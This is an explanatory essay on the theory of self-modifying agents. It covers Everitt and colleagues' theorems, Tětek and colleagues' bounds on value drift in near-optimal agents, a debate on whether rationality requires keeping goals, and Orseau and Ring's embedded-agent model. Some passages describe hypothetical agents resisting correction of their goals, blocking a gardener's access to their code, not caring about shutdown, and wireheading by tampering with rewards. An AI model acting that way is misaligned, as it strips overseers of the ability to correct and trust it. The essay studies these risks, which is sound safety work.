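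Everitt and colleagues point out that the result still holds if the hedonistic agent correctly predicts its future policy, which is why the table gives both policies for it. The prediction doesn't deter the agent, because it doesn't mind playing badly if its future self is satisfied. In their worst scenario, the agent cares only about surviving to enjoy its perfect scores after modifying itself, and may be hard to stop. In a milder one, it doesn't care whether anyone shuts it down. They leave open which conditions would lead to each outcome.

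Under Theorem 15, self-modification makes no difference to the value an ignorant agent calculates, provided that utility, belief and all the named policies are independent of past modifications. Two policies that behave identically, except that they select different successors after a certain history, then have the same ignorant value. The ignorant agent therefore has no motive either to damage itself or to avoid damage, and in the whisky-and-gold test it would drink the whisky.

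Designers who picture their agent as standing outside its environment will typically build an ignorant agent. An agent with an accurate model of self-modification is also ignorant in this sense if its procedure for calculating value doesn't use that part of the model. Hibbard's result holds for ignorant agents too. They are indifferent to editing, so at least one optimal policy never edits, but many others do. The existence of a safe optimal policy therefore gives little assurance to someone who doesn't know which optimal policy the agent has.

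### Why the realistic agent makes only harmless edits

Theorem 16 concerns an agent whose first policy is optimal by the realistic value function. It assumes modification-independence, meaning that beliefs and utility do not depend on which modifications the agent has made. Under these conditions, at any later step and after any series of percepts, the agent's current policy will choose an action exactly as valuable, judged by the original utility function, as the one the first policy would have chosen.

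The agent may still edit itself. It could switch to a program that reaches the same decisions by a different method, or change which of two equally good actions it picks. But no number of edits lowers the value of what it does.

The proof is by induction. The first policy chooses optimally by assumption. Suppose that the policy at some step also chooses optimally, but its action selects a successor that would act badly after one possible percept, say a reading of *dry*. It could instead have taken the same world action and selected the original policy. By modification-independence, each percept would have had the same probability either way. The original policy would have done at least as well after every other percept and strictly better after *dry*, so selecting the bad successor was not optimal, which contradicts the assumption. The successor must therefore choose optimally too, and the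 same argument applies to every later successor.

Everitt and colleagues remark that the good performance of realistic agents is nearly a tautology, since the realistic value function is defined as the expected utility that the agent will actually obtain by its original standard. The proof also shows that each new version remains optimal, even when the agent breaks ties arbitrarily. Every version of the agent still meets the first version's standard, whereas Gandhi's limit moved with every pill because each version of him measured the next change from himself.

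A perfect agent also has nothing to gain from self-modification in this model, because its first policy is already the best one available. The model therefore leaves out a large part of Omohundro's picture, in which goal-seeking systems also have a drive to improve themselves. Everitt and colleagues mention saving computing time as a benefit of self-modification and a reason not to punish all edits, but their model puts no penalty on computing time.

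### Surely or almost surely

Tětek and colleagues give a shorter proof of the theorem, deriving it from a more general result about agents that choose imperfectly. Any expected loss at a later step is also a loss when valued from the first step, though discounting makes it smaller. If the first policy is optimal, the loss valued from the first step is zero, so the expected loss at every later step is also zero.

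An expected loss of zero still allows losses in cases with zero probability. Tětek and colleagues therefore claim only that the values are equal "almost surely", meaning with probability 1, whereas Everitt and colleagues claim equality for every sequence of percepts. Tětek and colleagues say a counterexample to the stronger claim is easy to find, but they do not give one.

Suppose the robot is certain that its sensor will never read *dry* after watering. It could then adopt a program that waits forever after such a reading, without losing any expected value. If the reading came anyway, the plant would die. This case would be a counterexample, but both papers exclude it by defining a belief as giving every percept a probability above zero. Every finite series of percepts then has a positive probability, so the two versions of the theorem agree. The correction matters only for beliefs that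 treat some percepts as impossible.

### Where the theorem stops applying

The theorem holds only for histories that the agent's own choices can produce. Everitt and colleagues note that a later policy may act badly in other histories, since this should never affect what the agent does. Suppose the robot waters at the first step and then adopts a program that works normally but never waters again if its records show that it waited at the first step. The flaw does no harm as long as the records are accurate. But if a memory fault, which the model does not allow for, later changed the first entry from *water* to *wait*, the robot would let the plant die.

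Modification-independence is a stronger condition than it may appear. Everitt and colleagues describe it as mainly a technical assumption about beliefs, reasonable if the agent's internals have some integrity. The Simpleton Gambit violates it, because the environment reads the agent's code and rewards a particular edit. The offer to Gandhi also violates it, because he gets a million dollars only if he takes the pill. The theorem therefore doesn't apply in either case. An embedded agent will often face milder violations, since edits use battery power and people who inspect an agent's code may treat it differently depending on what they find.

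The condition on utility has an advantage, though. The theorem shows that a realistic agent does not need a penalty for self-modification in its utility function to prevent bad edits. To write such a penalty, designers would have to separate harmful edits from useful ones, which may be difficult.

The agent must also know which actions modify it and how. The chess agent can reject the command only because it knows what the command does. Someone who had never heard of alcohol might drink the whisky even with the best goals and planning. Everitt and colleagues consider letting the agent learn such effects, instead of giving it that knowledge from the start, an important next step.

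The proof also depends on the agent always being able to stay unchanged. In the model, the agent can combine any world action with its original policy, so it never has to choose between doing something useful and remaining intact. An embedded agent may have to make that choice. If the only way to the plant is across a wet floor that might damage the robot's circuits, the robot can either risk the damage or stay put and let the soil dry out. Going may well be better, even though the robot could perform worse afterwards. The theorem also assumes that the agent always chooses perfectly, and small errors in choice can undo its guarantee.

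Finally, the chess agent can obtain high scores without editing itself. It could alter the chessboard program to send a reward of 1 after every move. Everitt and colleagues count this as wireheading, in which an agent subverts the evidence or reward coming from its environment. Because the agent's original utility function is just the latest reward, a realistic agent would have a strong incentive to do this. The theorem protects only the function that scores the percepts, so the agent can still tamper with the percepts.

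### A wrong goal gets the same protection

Suppose the pot contains a cactus, and the gardener realizes that moist soil was the wrong goal. She offers the robot a new utility function that gives 1 for dry soil. The realistic robot evaluates this offer with its present function. If it waters once more while accepting the change and then waits forever, it expects 0.9 now and 0.9 × (0.2 × 10) = 1.8 later, or 2.7 in total, compared with 9 for refusing. The robot therefore refuses, and it would block the gardener's access to its code if it could do so while giving up little utility.

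This is the same calculation that stopped the chess agent from ruining itself. Because it uses only the present goal, the agent resists repairs to that goal as well as corruptions of it. Everitt and colleagues list this resistance as the main risk of realistic agents, and it conflicts with corrigibility, the disposition to accept correction.

A similar problem affects agents that are supposed to learn their goals. Suppose the robot's utility function changes as it finds out what the gardener likes. Tomorrow's revision is likely to lead to worse results by the standard of today's function, so a realistic robot will want to rewrite itself to stop learning. Designers can avoid this particular conflict by giving the robot one fixed utility function that scores histories by what the gardener turns out to want. Learning about the gardener then helps the robot achieve its goal without changing that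 goal.

Self-modification also puts exploration at risk. An agent that occasionally tries actions it considers inferior may discover that its picture of the world is wrong. But if the robot waits at random in a tenth of its steps, its expected utility per step falls from 0.9 to 0.83 and the value of its policy from 9 to 8.3. A realistic agent therefore sees removing the random waiting as an improvement, and may then never discover that its picture is wrong.

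### Does rationality require an agent to keep its goals?

Everitt and colleagues show what follows if an agent judges the future by its present goal, but they do not show that every rational agent must do so. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, by the philosophers Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), argues that rationality does not require it. The paper disputes one part of the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that a superintelligent AI would pursue certain intermediate goals whatever its final goals were, because those intermediate goals are useful for almost anything.

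They distinguish means-rationality, adopting suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, choosing one's ends for good reasons. The convergence thesis relies only on means-rationality. They argue that an agent that gives up a goal never fails to take a required means to a goal it has, because it has not yet failed while it has the goal, and by the time the goal goes unachieved, it no longer has that goal.

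In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, his post on the forum LessWrong about the paper, Southan argues only that an agent that abandoned its goals would not be irrational in its choice of means. He accepts that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and so can be rational. He does not predict that AI systems will abandon their goals.

One critic in the discussion replies by varying an example from the paper. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. She knows that unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose interest overnight and never finish. The critic agrees that she does nothing irrational on the second day, when she no longer cares about the wall. But when she decides not to press the button, she still wants the wall to be blue and is rejecting something necessary to achieve that.

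Southan and his co-authors anticipate this reply, which they call the delay objection. They accept that it would normally be irrational for Marian to throw away a means she will need later, such as her paint. They make an exception when the means she throws away is the goal itself, because she will no longer have that goal when she fails to reach it. The critic answers that the irrationality lies in rejecting a necessary means rather than in failing to reach the goal, and that Marian rejects it on the first day, whatever she wants on the second.

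The critic has the stronger argument. If it mattered whether a person still had the goal at the moment of failure, a dying woman who wanted her children to inherit her house could refuse to sign a will without being irrational, because she will have no goals when the house goes to someone else. Yet she seems to be plainly failing to do what her goal requires. People commonly have goals about times when they will no longer be there to pursue them, and it is hard to see why a time after a change of mind should be different. The difference is even smaller for an embedded agent, since its future self is one more part of the world that its present actions affect.

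Another reply is that the argument applies only to very short-sighted agents. A commenter named Petr imagines an agent choosing between two actions that each make ten paperclips, one of which also changes its goal to making cakes. An agent that cares only about the immediate result is indifferent between them. An agent that wants to maximize the number of paperclips it makes over its lifetime prefers the action that keeps its goal, because it would make no more paperclips after the change. Southan answers that short-sightedness doesn't matter, since he is asking which actions are irrational, not which are best under a particular utility function.

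The disagreement seems to be about what it means to have a goal. Petr gives the example of Ronya, whose goal is to eat cake whenever someone offers it. She gives up the goal on Monday night and declines a piece of cake on Tuesday. Petr counts one failure if she abandons the goal and none if she keeps it. Southan counts none even if she abandons it, because by Tuesday the goal is no longer hers. Seth Herd, another participant, objects that having a goal means tending to act to bring it about, and that an agent lacks this tendency if the goal's future failure doesn't matter to it.

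An agent designed to minimize failures as Southan counts them would always want to drop any goal it might fail to achieve, which is close to what the hedonistic agent does. Suppose that Ronya has a ten per cent chance of failing to eat the cake if she keeps her goal. She then expects 0.1 failures if she keeps it and none if she gives it up. Southan rejects the comparison with Theorem 14 because his argument is not about satisfying the agent, and abandoning a goal need not satisfy anything. But an agent that calculates value has to assign some value to futures in which it has lost its present goal, and that value largely determines whether it protects the goal.

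A weaker version of Omohundro's claim holds even if Southan and his co-authors are right. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses decision theory to study agents with randomly selected basic desires, and finds that instrumental rationality biases their choices towards preserving those desires. This bias is compatible with Southan's view that keeping a goal is usually useful but never required.

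Theorem 16 also still holds, because it concerns only agents that maximize the realistic value function. It is an open question how many advanced systems will be of that kind. One of Southan's critics thinks developers will probably build such systems, because humans are roughly like that and nobody has a good plan for making very useful AI systems that are not. Southan finds this plausible, but notes that it is a prediction about which agents people will build, whereas the convergence thesis was supposed to hold even for a superintelligence unlike anything we know.

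## A nearly rational agent that can rewrite itself

The guarantee in Theorem 16 applies only to an agent that always picks the best available action. An agent in a complex environment is unlikely to manage that, so the theorem would be more useful if a slightly imperfect agent also lost only slightly by modifying itself. Tětek and colleagues examined whether this is so by adding small errors to the model of Everitt and colleagues. They found that the most an agent can lose through errors in its knowledge does not grow over time. Errors in its choices are more dangerous, because the performance of an agent that begins almost perfect may decline exponentially until it achieves nothing.

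### Four kinds of imperfection

An ε-optimizer is an agent whose choice falls short of the best attainable value by at most ε. In the earlier example with γ = 0.9, the plant robot lost 0.7 in value by waiting once, so a robot that waits once is a 0.7-optimizer but not a 0.5-optimizer. An agent that can modify itself also chooses its next policy, so it can fall short by picking a poor world action or a poor next policy.

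The other three imperfections concern knowledge. These agents choose perfectly, but they calculate value from something inaccurate:

- An ε-misaligned agent has a utility function that differs from the correct one by up to ε at any step. The correct function is the one that represents what humans want.
- An ε-ignorant agent has a belief that gives slightly wrong probabilities. For any set of percepts, its probability is within ε of the correct one.
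- An impatient agent uses a discount factor, γ, that is smaller than the correct one, γ*. (Tětek and colleagues leave aside agents that discount too little, because planning for the long term is hard and real agents are more likely to plan for too short a time.)

They measure the damage at step t by comparing the best value attainable from the agent's situation at that step with the value the agent will actually get. They compute both values afresh at step t, so the loss does not shrink merely because t is large. The loss cannot exceed the maximum value, 1/(1−γ). The examples below use γ = 0.99 unless otherwise stated, which makes this maximum 100.

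The rest of the model is the one that Everitt and colleagues used, with unlimited editing and modification-independence, and nobody corrects the agent.

### The exponential bound

Theorem 7 concerns an agent that is an ε-optimizer at the first step. At step t, its expected loss is at most

min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1−γ)).

To prove this, let δ be the expected loss at step t. Discounted to step 1, this loss is γ^(t−1)δ, which cannot exceed ε because the agent began as an ε-optimizer. Therefore δ is at most ε/γ^(t−1). It also cannot exceed 1/(1−γ), the largest possible loss.

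If ε is 0, the bound is 0 at every step, which gives the theorem of Everitt and colleagues. But if ε is slightly above 0, the bound grows exponentially. Suppose ε is 0.1, a thousandth of the maximum. Since 0.99²²⁹ is almost 0.1, the bound grows tenfold about every 229 steps. It is 0.1 at step 1, about 1 at step 230, about 10 at step 459 and 100 at step 689, when the agent may lose everything.

### An agent that nearly reaches the bound

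Tětek and colleagues construct an agent whose loss nearly reaches the upper bound, which shows that the bound is not far above what an agent can lose.

Suppose the plant robot scores 1 whenever it waters and 0 whenever it waits, whatever the sensor shows. It has an endless list of policies, π₁, π₂, π₃, .... Each policy acts for one step and then selects the next one on the list. Policies π₁ to π₆₈₈ water, and all the later ones wait. The robot therefore acts perfectly for 688 steps and scores 0 on every step after that.

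The collapse hardly matters when valued from step 1, because everything from step 689 onwards is worth only 0.99⁶⁸⁸ × 100, or about 0.099. So π₁ is a 0.1-optimizer. At step 2, the collapse is one step closer and the loss is 1/0.99 times as large, about 0.1003, so π₂ is not a 0.1-optimizer. Each policy's loss is about one per cent larger than that of the policy before it.

| Step | What the robot does | Loss from this step on | Bound |
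|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Waters | 0.099 | 0.1 |
| 230 | Waters | 0.99 | 1.0 |
| 459 | Waters | 9.9 | 10.0 |
| 688 | Waters | 99 | 99.7 |
| 689 | Waits | 100 | 100 |

For any ε and γ, an agent built this way loses at least γ times the bound, which here is at least 99 per cent of it.

Making the agent more accurate at the start does little to delay the collapse. If ε is 0.01 instead of 0.1, the robot can act perfectly for 917 steps instead of 688. If ε is a millionth of 0.1, it can do so for 2,062 steps, about three times as many as with 0.1.

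The discount factor makes a much bigger difference, because an agent that discounts the future more heavily can ignore nearer disasters. If the initial loss may again be a thousandth of the maximum, the robot can collapse after 66 good steps with γ = 0.9, but only after 6,905 with γ = 0.999.

### Gradual decline and sudden failure

The robot waters the plant at every one of its first 688 steps, and only the quality of its policies declines. The policy in charge at step 300 leads to a loss of about 2, and the one at step 600 to a loss of about 41, although both water the plant exactly as π₁ did. To notice the decline, an inspector would have to work out where the chain of successors leads.

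Any agent whose loss grows as fast as the bound allows will fail suddenly, as the agent in the example does. The loss at any step is the utility the agent fails to earn at that step, plus γ times the loss at the next step. The loss can therefore grow by the full factor of 1/γ only if the agent earns all the utility it could at the current step, so the agent has to behave perfectly until the loss reaches its maximum.

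An agent whose behaviour worsens gradually can also end up useless, but it takes longer. Suppose the robot earns 0.0005 less than it could at the first step, and this shortfall grows by half a per cent at each later step. The robot is still a 0.1-optimizer at the start, but after about 1,500 steps it earns nothing. An observer has more time to act and gets some warning from the robot's behaviour.

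### A bound on the average

Theorem 7 limits the expected loss, which is an average over the percepts the agent might receive, so a particular agent can still lose everything almost immediately.

Suppose the first sensor reading has a one in a thousand chance of being *dry*. The robot selects a successor that will water forever if the reading is *moist* but never water again if it is *dry*. If the reading is *dry*, the robot loses all 100 at step 2. The expected loss, valued from step 1, is 0.001 × 0.99 × 100 = 0.099, so the robot is still a 0.1-optimizer. Tětek and colleagues give an example of this kind, but the printed version swaps the percepts, so that the bad action follows the common one. The agent as printed would lose nearly everything and would not be an ε-optimizer.

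The same tolerance can therefore permit an unlikely disaster early on or a certain one later. With ε = 0.1, the chance of losing everything can be about 0.1 per cent at step 2, 1 per cent at step 230, 10 per cent at step 459 or 100 per cent at step 689. In a large group of robots, the owners could learn from an early disaster that the design was faulty. In the chain of policies, all the robots stop watering at the same step, so no earlier failure warns the owners.

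### Why errors of knowledge do not accumulate

An agent that chooses perfectly using inaccurate knowledge is still perfectly rational by its own standard, so Theorem 16 applies to it. Every later version is optimal by that same slightly wrong standard, so the most the agent can lose is the same at step 1,000 as at step 1.

This limit depends on how badly the agent can misjudge a policy. If its estimate of each policy's value is off by at most d, it may overrate its chosen policy by d and underrate the best one by d, so the chosen policy can be up to 2d worse than the best.

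For an ε-misaligned agent, the errors in utility add up to at most ε(1 + γ + γ² + …) = ε/(1−γ). Its loss is therefore at most

2ε/(1−γ).

With ε = 0.01, this is 2 out of 100. The agent can lose this much if watering with a full can is really worth 1 and watering with a half-full can is worth 0.98, but it scores both at 0.99. Since the scores are equal, it may use the half-full can every time and get 98 instead of 100.

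### A constant loss can be large

An error in belief can do far more damage than an error in utility of the same size, because small errors in probability compound. If the agent's probabilities can be wrong by ε at each step, its probabilities for a series of t percepts can be wrong by 1 − (1−ε)^t. With ε = 0.01, that is 0.01 for one step, about 0.10 for ten and about 0.50 for 69. Adding these errors up over time gives a limit on the loss of

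2/(1−γ) − 2/(1−γ(1−ε)).

With ε = 0.01, the limit is about 99.5 out of 100, so it guarantees almost nothing. Reducing ε to 0.0001 lowers the limit to about 2.

The limit for ε = 0.01 is only slightly pessimistic. Suppose the plant is a seedling that dies the first time its soil dries out, and the robot scores 1 at each step as long as no earlier reading has been *dry*. Careful watering always keeps the soil moist, while careless watering does so with a probability of 0.98. The robot believes the probability is 0.99 either way, so it has no reason to prefer careful watering. If it waters carelessly, the seedling has only about an even chance of surviving 34 steps, and the robot's policy is worth 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.98), or about 34, instead of 100. The robot loses about 66 because of an error of 0.01 in each probability.

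Tětek and colleagues use this construction to show that their limit is at most twice as large as it needs to be. They also consider relative errors, where the ratio of the believed probability to the correct one stays between 1/(1+ε) and 1+ε. An agent with a relative error of 0.01 can still lose about 66, and the limit for relative errors is at most four times as large as it needs to be.

Impatience can do just as much harm. Suppose the robot can either use up its water tank, which keeps the soil moist for 69 steps and then leaves it dry for ever, or spend those 69 steps connecting itself to a tap, after which the soil is always moist. With γ = 0.99, the first 69 steps are worth 50.02 and all later steps together are worth 49.98, so the robot uses up the tank. But if the correct discount factor is 0.999, using the tank is worth about 67 out of a maximum of 1,000 and connecting to the tap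 is worth about 933, so the robot loses about 867 by using the tank.

This is the worst case for an impatient agent. It takes everything now and gives up everything later, with the division at the point where its own discounting makes the two halves equal. If h = −1/log₂γ is the number of steps after which γ^h has fallen to a half, the loss is about (2γ*^h − 1)/(1−γ*) when γ is close to 1. (The paper's summary omits the minus sign in h. Without it, the formula would allow losses above the maximum.)

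| Imperfection | Limit on the loss | Example | Limit in the example | Does the limit grow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suboptimal choice | min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1−γ)) | ε = 0.1 | 0.1 at step 1, 100 at step 689 | Yes |
| Wrong utility | 2ε/(1−γ) | ε = 0.01 | 2 out of 100 | No |
| Wrong belief | 2/(1−γ) − 2/(1−γ(1−ε)) | ε = 0.01 | 99.5 out of 100 | No |
| Wrong discounting | About (2γ*^h − 1)/(1−γ*) | γ = 0.99, γ* = 0.999 | 867 out of 1,000 | No |

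Tětek and colleagues conclude that self-modification seems less dangerous in agents with imperfect knowledge than in agents with imperfect choice. This is right about the danger that self-modification adds, but imperfect knowledge isn't necessarily the smaller problem overall, since an agent with a slightly wrong belief may be nearly useless from the first step.

### What a constant limit leaves open

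The loss can grow until it reaches the limit, which stays the same. The robot that sees no difference between a full can and a half-full one might use the full can for a thousand steps and then switch.

In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) construct a more striking case, in which a program goes through a series of updates. In a version with ten tasks, the program initially solves all ten, but too slowly for a timed test, so its true score is 10 and its test score is 0. Each update makes the program solve one task quickly and give up on another. After five updates, the test score has risen to 5 and the true score has fallen to 5. An automated gate that judged updates by the test score would accept every one, even if it measured that score perfectly.

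The result is compatible with the constant limit for wrong utility, which is reassuring only if it is low. The test score started as far from the true score as possible, so the corresponding limit would have been too high to rule out the decline.

This measure of loss also misses some of the damage. It compares the agent's results with the best that anyone could still achieve from the same situation, and once the seedling is dead, nothing more can be achieved. By step 230, the carelessly watered seedling has only a one per cent chance of being alive, and the robot's expected loss from then on has fallen below 1 because even the best care would probably achieve nothing.

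### Random errors

The limits so far cover the worst possible errors of a given size. For errors of knowledge, Tětek and colleagues show that randomness reduces the harm only by a constant factor, even though random errors would sometimes be too high and sometimes too low.

In Theorem 10, each utility is too high or too low by ε, with equal probability and independently of the others, except that no utility can go above 1. If ε = 0.01, the robot with the two cans scores the full can, which is really worth 1, at either 0.99 or 1, and the half-full can, which is really worth 0.98, at either 0.97 or 0.99. It therefore chooses correctly unless both scores are 0.99, which happens a quarter of the time. If it then uses the half-full can, it loses 0.02. The expected loss is 0.005 per step and 0.5 in total, or ε/(2(1−γ)) in general, which is a quarter of the worst-case limit.

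Theorem 12 does the same for beliefs, using a case like the seedling. The robot now waters carelessly with a probability of at least one in eight at each step. The resulting loss is

1/(1−γ) − 1/(1−γ(1−ε/8)),

or about 11 out of 100 with ε = 0.01. For relative errors, 16 replaces 8 and the loss is about 6. The worst-case limit is never more than 16 times the loss for absolute errors, or 32 times for relative ones.

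The agent picks the course of action that looks best, and an action is more likely to look best if the agent has overrated it. The random errors that affect its behaviour therefore tend to be overestimates, so they don't cancel out. However, the figures come from environments constructed to show this effect, and the agent would lose nothing in an environment where every action was equally good.

There is no similar theorem for random errors of choice, and this gap matters because only errors of choice can make the limit grow. The paper suggests studying agents whose errors are negligible on average but vary widely. Until someone does, it is unclear whether a typical ε-optimizer would decline exponentially or only one constructed to do so.

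### All four imperfections together

Theorem 14 shows that the expected loss of an agent with all four imperfections is at most the sum of the bounds for each imperfection alone. For a self-modifying agent, the bound for suboptimal choice grows with time, while the other three stay the same.

Suppose an agent has the correct discount factor, an ε of 0.1 for its choices, an error of 0.001 in its utility and an error of 0.0001 in its belief. The errors of knowledge contribute about 2.2 at every step. The errors of choice add only 0.1 at step 1, but they add 10 by step 459, and by step 689 they allow the agent to lose everything. Judging by step 1 alone, improving the agent's knowledge would seem much more urgent than improving its choices.

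The sum of the four limits is not much larger than the loss an agent can actually suffer. The largest limit is at least a quarter of the sum, and when γ is 0.5 or more, each imperfection can make an agent lose at least half of the corresponding limit. Some agent therefore loses at least an eighth of the sum, or a sixteenth if the error in belief is relative.

Tětek and colleagues also note that changing the agent's discount factor, γ, can sometimes improve the guarantee. A lower γ reduces the limits for wrong utility and wrong belief, because the agent doesn't look as far ahead and its errors have less time to add up. But it also makes the agent more impatient and lets errors of choice grow faster.

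### Does the result depend on discounting?

At step 1, the robot has hardly any reason to object to the chain of policies, because it calculates that it loses only 0.1 out of 100 by watering for 688 steps and then stopping forever. Anyone who really cared as little about the future as the robot does could accept that loss.

Tětek and colleagues concede this but reply that designers will probably introduce discounting for practical reasons, not because the future matters less to them. Optimizing for the distant future may take too much computation, and without discounting the value of an endless future may be infinite. A gardener who sets γ to 0.99 so that the robot can finish its calculations still wants a living plant at step 689. They therefore compute value afresh at step t, from the point of view of people alive then who share the original goals.

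The reply explains why the loss matters, but it also suggests that discounting is as responsible for the loss as self-modification. In slides for a 2021 workshop, Tětek and colleagues name exponential discounting as "the culprit" and call for alternatives. Without discounting, a loss at step t would count in full at step 1, so it could never exceed ε. A robot that ran for 1,000 steps with an ε of 0.1 could then lose at most 0.1 over the whole run.

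The problem would still be hard without discounting, because the robot would have to be as careful about step 1,000 as about step 1, and a limited agent might not manage an ε as small as 0.1. The paper proposes studying finite, undiscounted runs in future work. It adds that other alternatives to discounting are poorly developed and that current AI algorithms for open-ended tasks do not use them.

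Game theorists had already found the same effect in agents that do not modify themselves. *Contemporaneous Perfect Epsilon-Equilibria* (Mailath, Postlewaite and Samuelson, 2003) describes a single player who can either continue or quit in each period. Continuing has a payoff of 0, while quitting ends the game with a payoff of −1, so the player never gains by quitting. But if the discount factor is 0.99 and the player tolerates losses of up to 0.1, a plan to quit after 230 periods is acceptable, because a loss that far away is discounted to less than 0.1 at the start.

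Mailath and colleagues therefore distinguish between measuring a player's tolerance from the start of the game and from the moment the player acts. By the second standard, the player must always continue, because a player who quits loses the full 1 at that moment. The two standards agree if there is no discounting or if the tolerance is zero.

Theorem 7 measures ε from the first step. If every version of the agent had to be within ε of the best when it acted, the expected loss could never exceed ε, and the chain of policies would fail at π₂. Tětek and colleagues suggest that their results show value drift "even if the error is bounded at every step", but this is true only if one discounts each error back to the first step before comparing it with the bound.

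### What self-modification adds

A robot that never modifies itself and has the single fixed policy "water for 688 steps, then wait" behaves exactly like the robot with the chain of policies. The fixed-policy robot is a counterexample to part of Theorem 14 as stated. Under that part, an agent that cannot modify itself keeps its initial guarantee at every step if it is an ε-optimizer at the start. The fixed policy meets this condition but loses everything at step 689. The claim is correct for a policy that is within ε of the best after every possible history.

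Under this stricter requirement, self-modification does make a difference. The policy π₁ always waters, and whenever it is the current policy, the collapse is 688 steps away, so its loss is about 0.099 after any history. A robot that could not modify itself would keep π₁ and water for ever. The self-modifying robot uses π₁ only once, and its later policies do not meet the requirement.

If the gardener reinstalled π₁ at step 689, the robot would water for another 688 steps. Tětek and colleagues prove that restoring the first policy loses at most ε if that policy would still be an ε-optimizer in the situation the agent has reached, and it may gain much more. Reinstalling the fixed policy would achieve nothing, because the robot's history would still include the 688 waterings.

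This also explains why the player in the game of Mailath and colleagues is less worrying than a self-modifying agent. If the player reconsiders after 230 periods and still tolerates a loss of only 0.1, it will see that it loses 1 by quitting and carry on. A self-modifying agent may have replaced the part of itself that would have reconsidered. Its original tolerance is then no guarantee of what it will do, just as Gandhi's original limit of five pills is little guide to what he will do after taking fifty.

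However, Theorem 7 allows successors to get worse but doesn't imply that they tend to. The chain of policies declines because each policy selects a slightly worse successor. A policy that watered and always selected itself would be just as easy to write down and would lose nothing. Whether to expect a decline in practice therefore depends on how agents make mistakes when choosing successors, which the theorem doesn't describe.

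### Open questions about the theorem

Tětek and colleagues note that not every ε-optimizer will do as badly as the bound allows, and that any decline may be much slower. They study the worst case because it determines whether designers can have a formal guarantee. The workshop slides contain the unqualified claim that such agents "deteriorate exponentially in time".

The theorem seems to have received little direct response. A survey, *Rationality in current era* (2022), repeats the exponential decline result but neither extends nor disputes it. It also lists all four imperfections without explaining that only suboptimal choice causes the decline. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) concerns a different harm, in which an agent changes itself so much that it can no longer learn reliably from the data it has.

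An agent might protect itself if it knew that its choices were unreliable. The robot could reason that any policy it selects may be slightly worse than it looks, and that its successor will have the same trouble judging policies, so it should keep the policy it has. Tětek and colleagues ask whether such an agent would be more reluctant to modify itself. They cannot answer this with their model, because the agent's reasoning about its own errors is subject to those same errors. They suggest looking for models in which an agent can reason about its own limits more accurately than it can predict the rest of the world.

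## An agent that its environment can rewrite

An agent that distrusted its own judgement might decide never to edit itself. In the models of Everitt and colleagues and of Tětek and colleagues, it would then stay the same, because an agent in those models changes only by selecting a new policy. A real robot can change without choosing to. Its circuits corrode, its owner installs updates, and water from its watering can may run into its casing. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) defines a model that covers all these changes, in which the environment runs the agent's program and may produce a different agent at every step.

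### Moving the agent into the environment

Orseau and Ring begin with an intermediate model, which they call space-embedded. The environment stores the agent's code and memory. At each step, the agent proposes the next version of itself, and the environment returns the version that will actually run. For instance, the gardener might correct the plant robot's proposal before loading it, or a fault might corrupt part of it. But a separate machine of unlimited speed still runs the code, so the robot can do any amount of computation before the plant changes.

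Under space-time embedding, the agent no longer runs on a separate machine. The environment carries out the agent's computations along with everything else that happens, so the agent cannot use more time or memory than the environment provides. An agent that affects its own hardware also affects how it thinks. Orseau and Ring compare the environment to a Turing machine, an idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on tapes. One tape is for the agent, but it has no special protection, and the environment uses it like any other part of its working memory.

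### The value formula

In this model, π stands for the whole agent, meaning its program and everything in its memory, written as a string of bits. The formula has no separate actions or percepts. When the robot waters the plant, the environment reads an instruction from the robot's bits, and when the robot senses moisture, the environment writes a reading into them. A history is therefore just a sequence of agents, π₁, π₂, π₃ and so on.

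The value of a history that has reached step t−1 is

V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) × [γₜ u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ)].

- Σ is a sum over every agent πₜ that could exist at step t. The set of all possible agents is Π.
- ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) is the probability that the environment produces πₜ after that history.
- u(π₁…πₜ) is the utility, between 0 and 1, of the history up to and including πₜ.
- γₜ is the weight of step t. The weights add up to 1, so no value can be higher than 1. (A constant discount factor γ corresponds to the weights γₜ = (1−γ)γ^(t−1).)
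- The last V is the value of everything after step t, which comes from the same formula.

The optimal agent, π*, is the first agent with the highest value:

π* = argmax V(π₁), where π₁ has at most l bits.

"Argmax" means the π₁ for which V(π₁) is largest. Orseau and Ring add the limit l because the best first program might otherwise be infinitely long. They interpret l as the number of bits the programmers are ready to use. This limit applies only to π₁, so the environment may make later agents longer. The definition needs no limit on computing time, since the environment determines how much computing the agent does.

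In AIXI's formula, the agent picks the best action at every step. In Orseau and Ring's formula, the only choice is the initial program, π₁, and the rest of the formula averages over what the environment might do next. They accept that this means only those who write the initial program make a genuine choice.

### A robot that gets wet

Suppose the gardener is deciding between two programs for the plant robot. The quick program pours water from above, which always leaves the soil moist but soaks the circuit board with probability 0.5. A soaked board turns the program into one that waits forever, and after waiting, the soil is moist with probability 0.2, as before. The careful program pours from the side, which leaves the soil moist with probability 0.9 and never wets the board. Neither program contains an instruction to modify itself.

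The gardener installs π₁ and cares equally about the next two steps, so γ₂ and γ₃ are each ½ and all other weights are 0. Utility is 1 if the latest reading in the agent's memory is *moist* and 0 otherwise.

After the quick program has watered once, π₂ is equally likely to be the same program or the damaged one. The reading is moist in both cases, so the first watering contributes ½ × 1 = 0.5. The next step contributes another 0.5 if the program is intact, for a total of 1, but only ½ × 0.2 = 0.1 if it is damaged, for a total of 0.6. The value of the quick program is therefore ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.6 = 0.8.

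The careful program has a value of ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.9 = 0.9, so it is the better choice. A gardener who assumed that programs stay as she wrote them would give the quick program a value of 1 and choose it instead.

Now suppose the board is so old that it has an even chance of failing after the first step, whichever program it runs. The quick program is still worth 0.8, but the careful one is worth only 0.45 + ½ × (½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.2) = 0.725. Pouring from the side no longer protects the board, so the gardener should choose the quick program.

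She could do better still with a spare copy on a second board, ready to take over if the first board fails. If the quick program is 600 bits long and l is 1,000, she cannot install two copies. But she could install a 700-bit program that waters and also writes the spare copy during the first step, because the limit does not apply to π₂.

### Changes that the agent did not select

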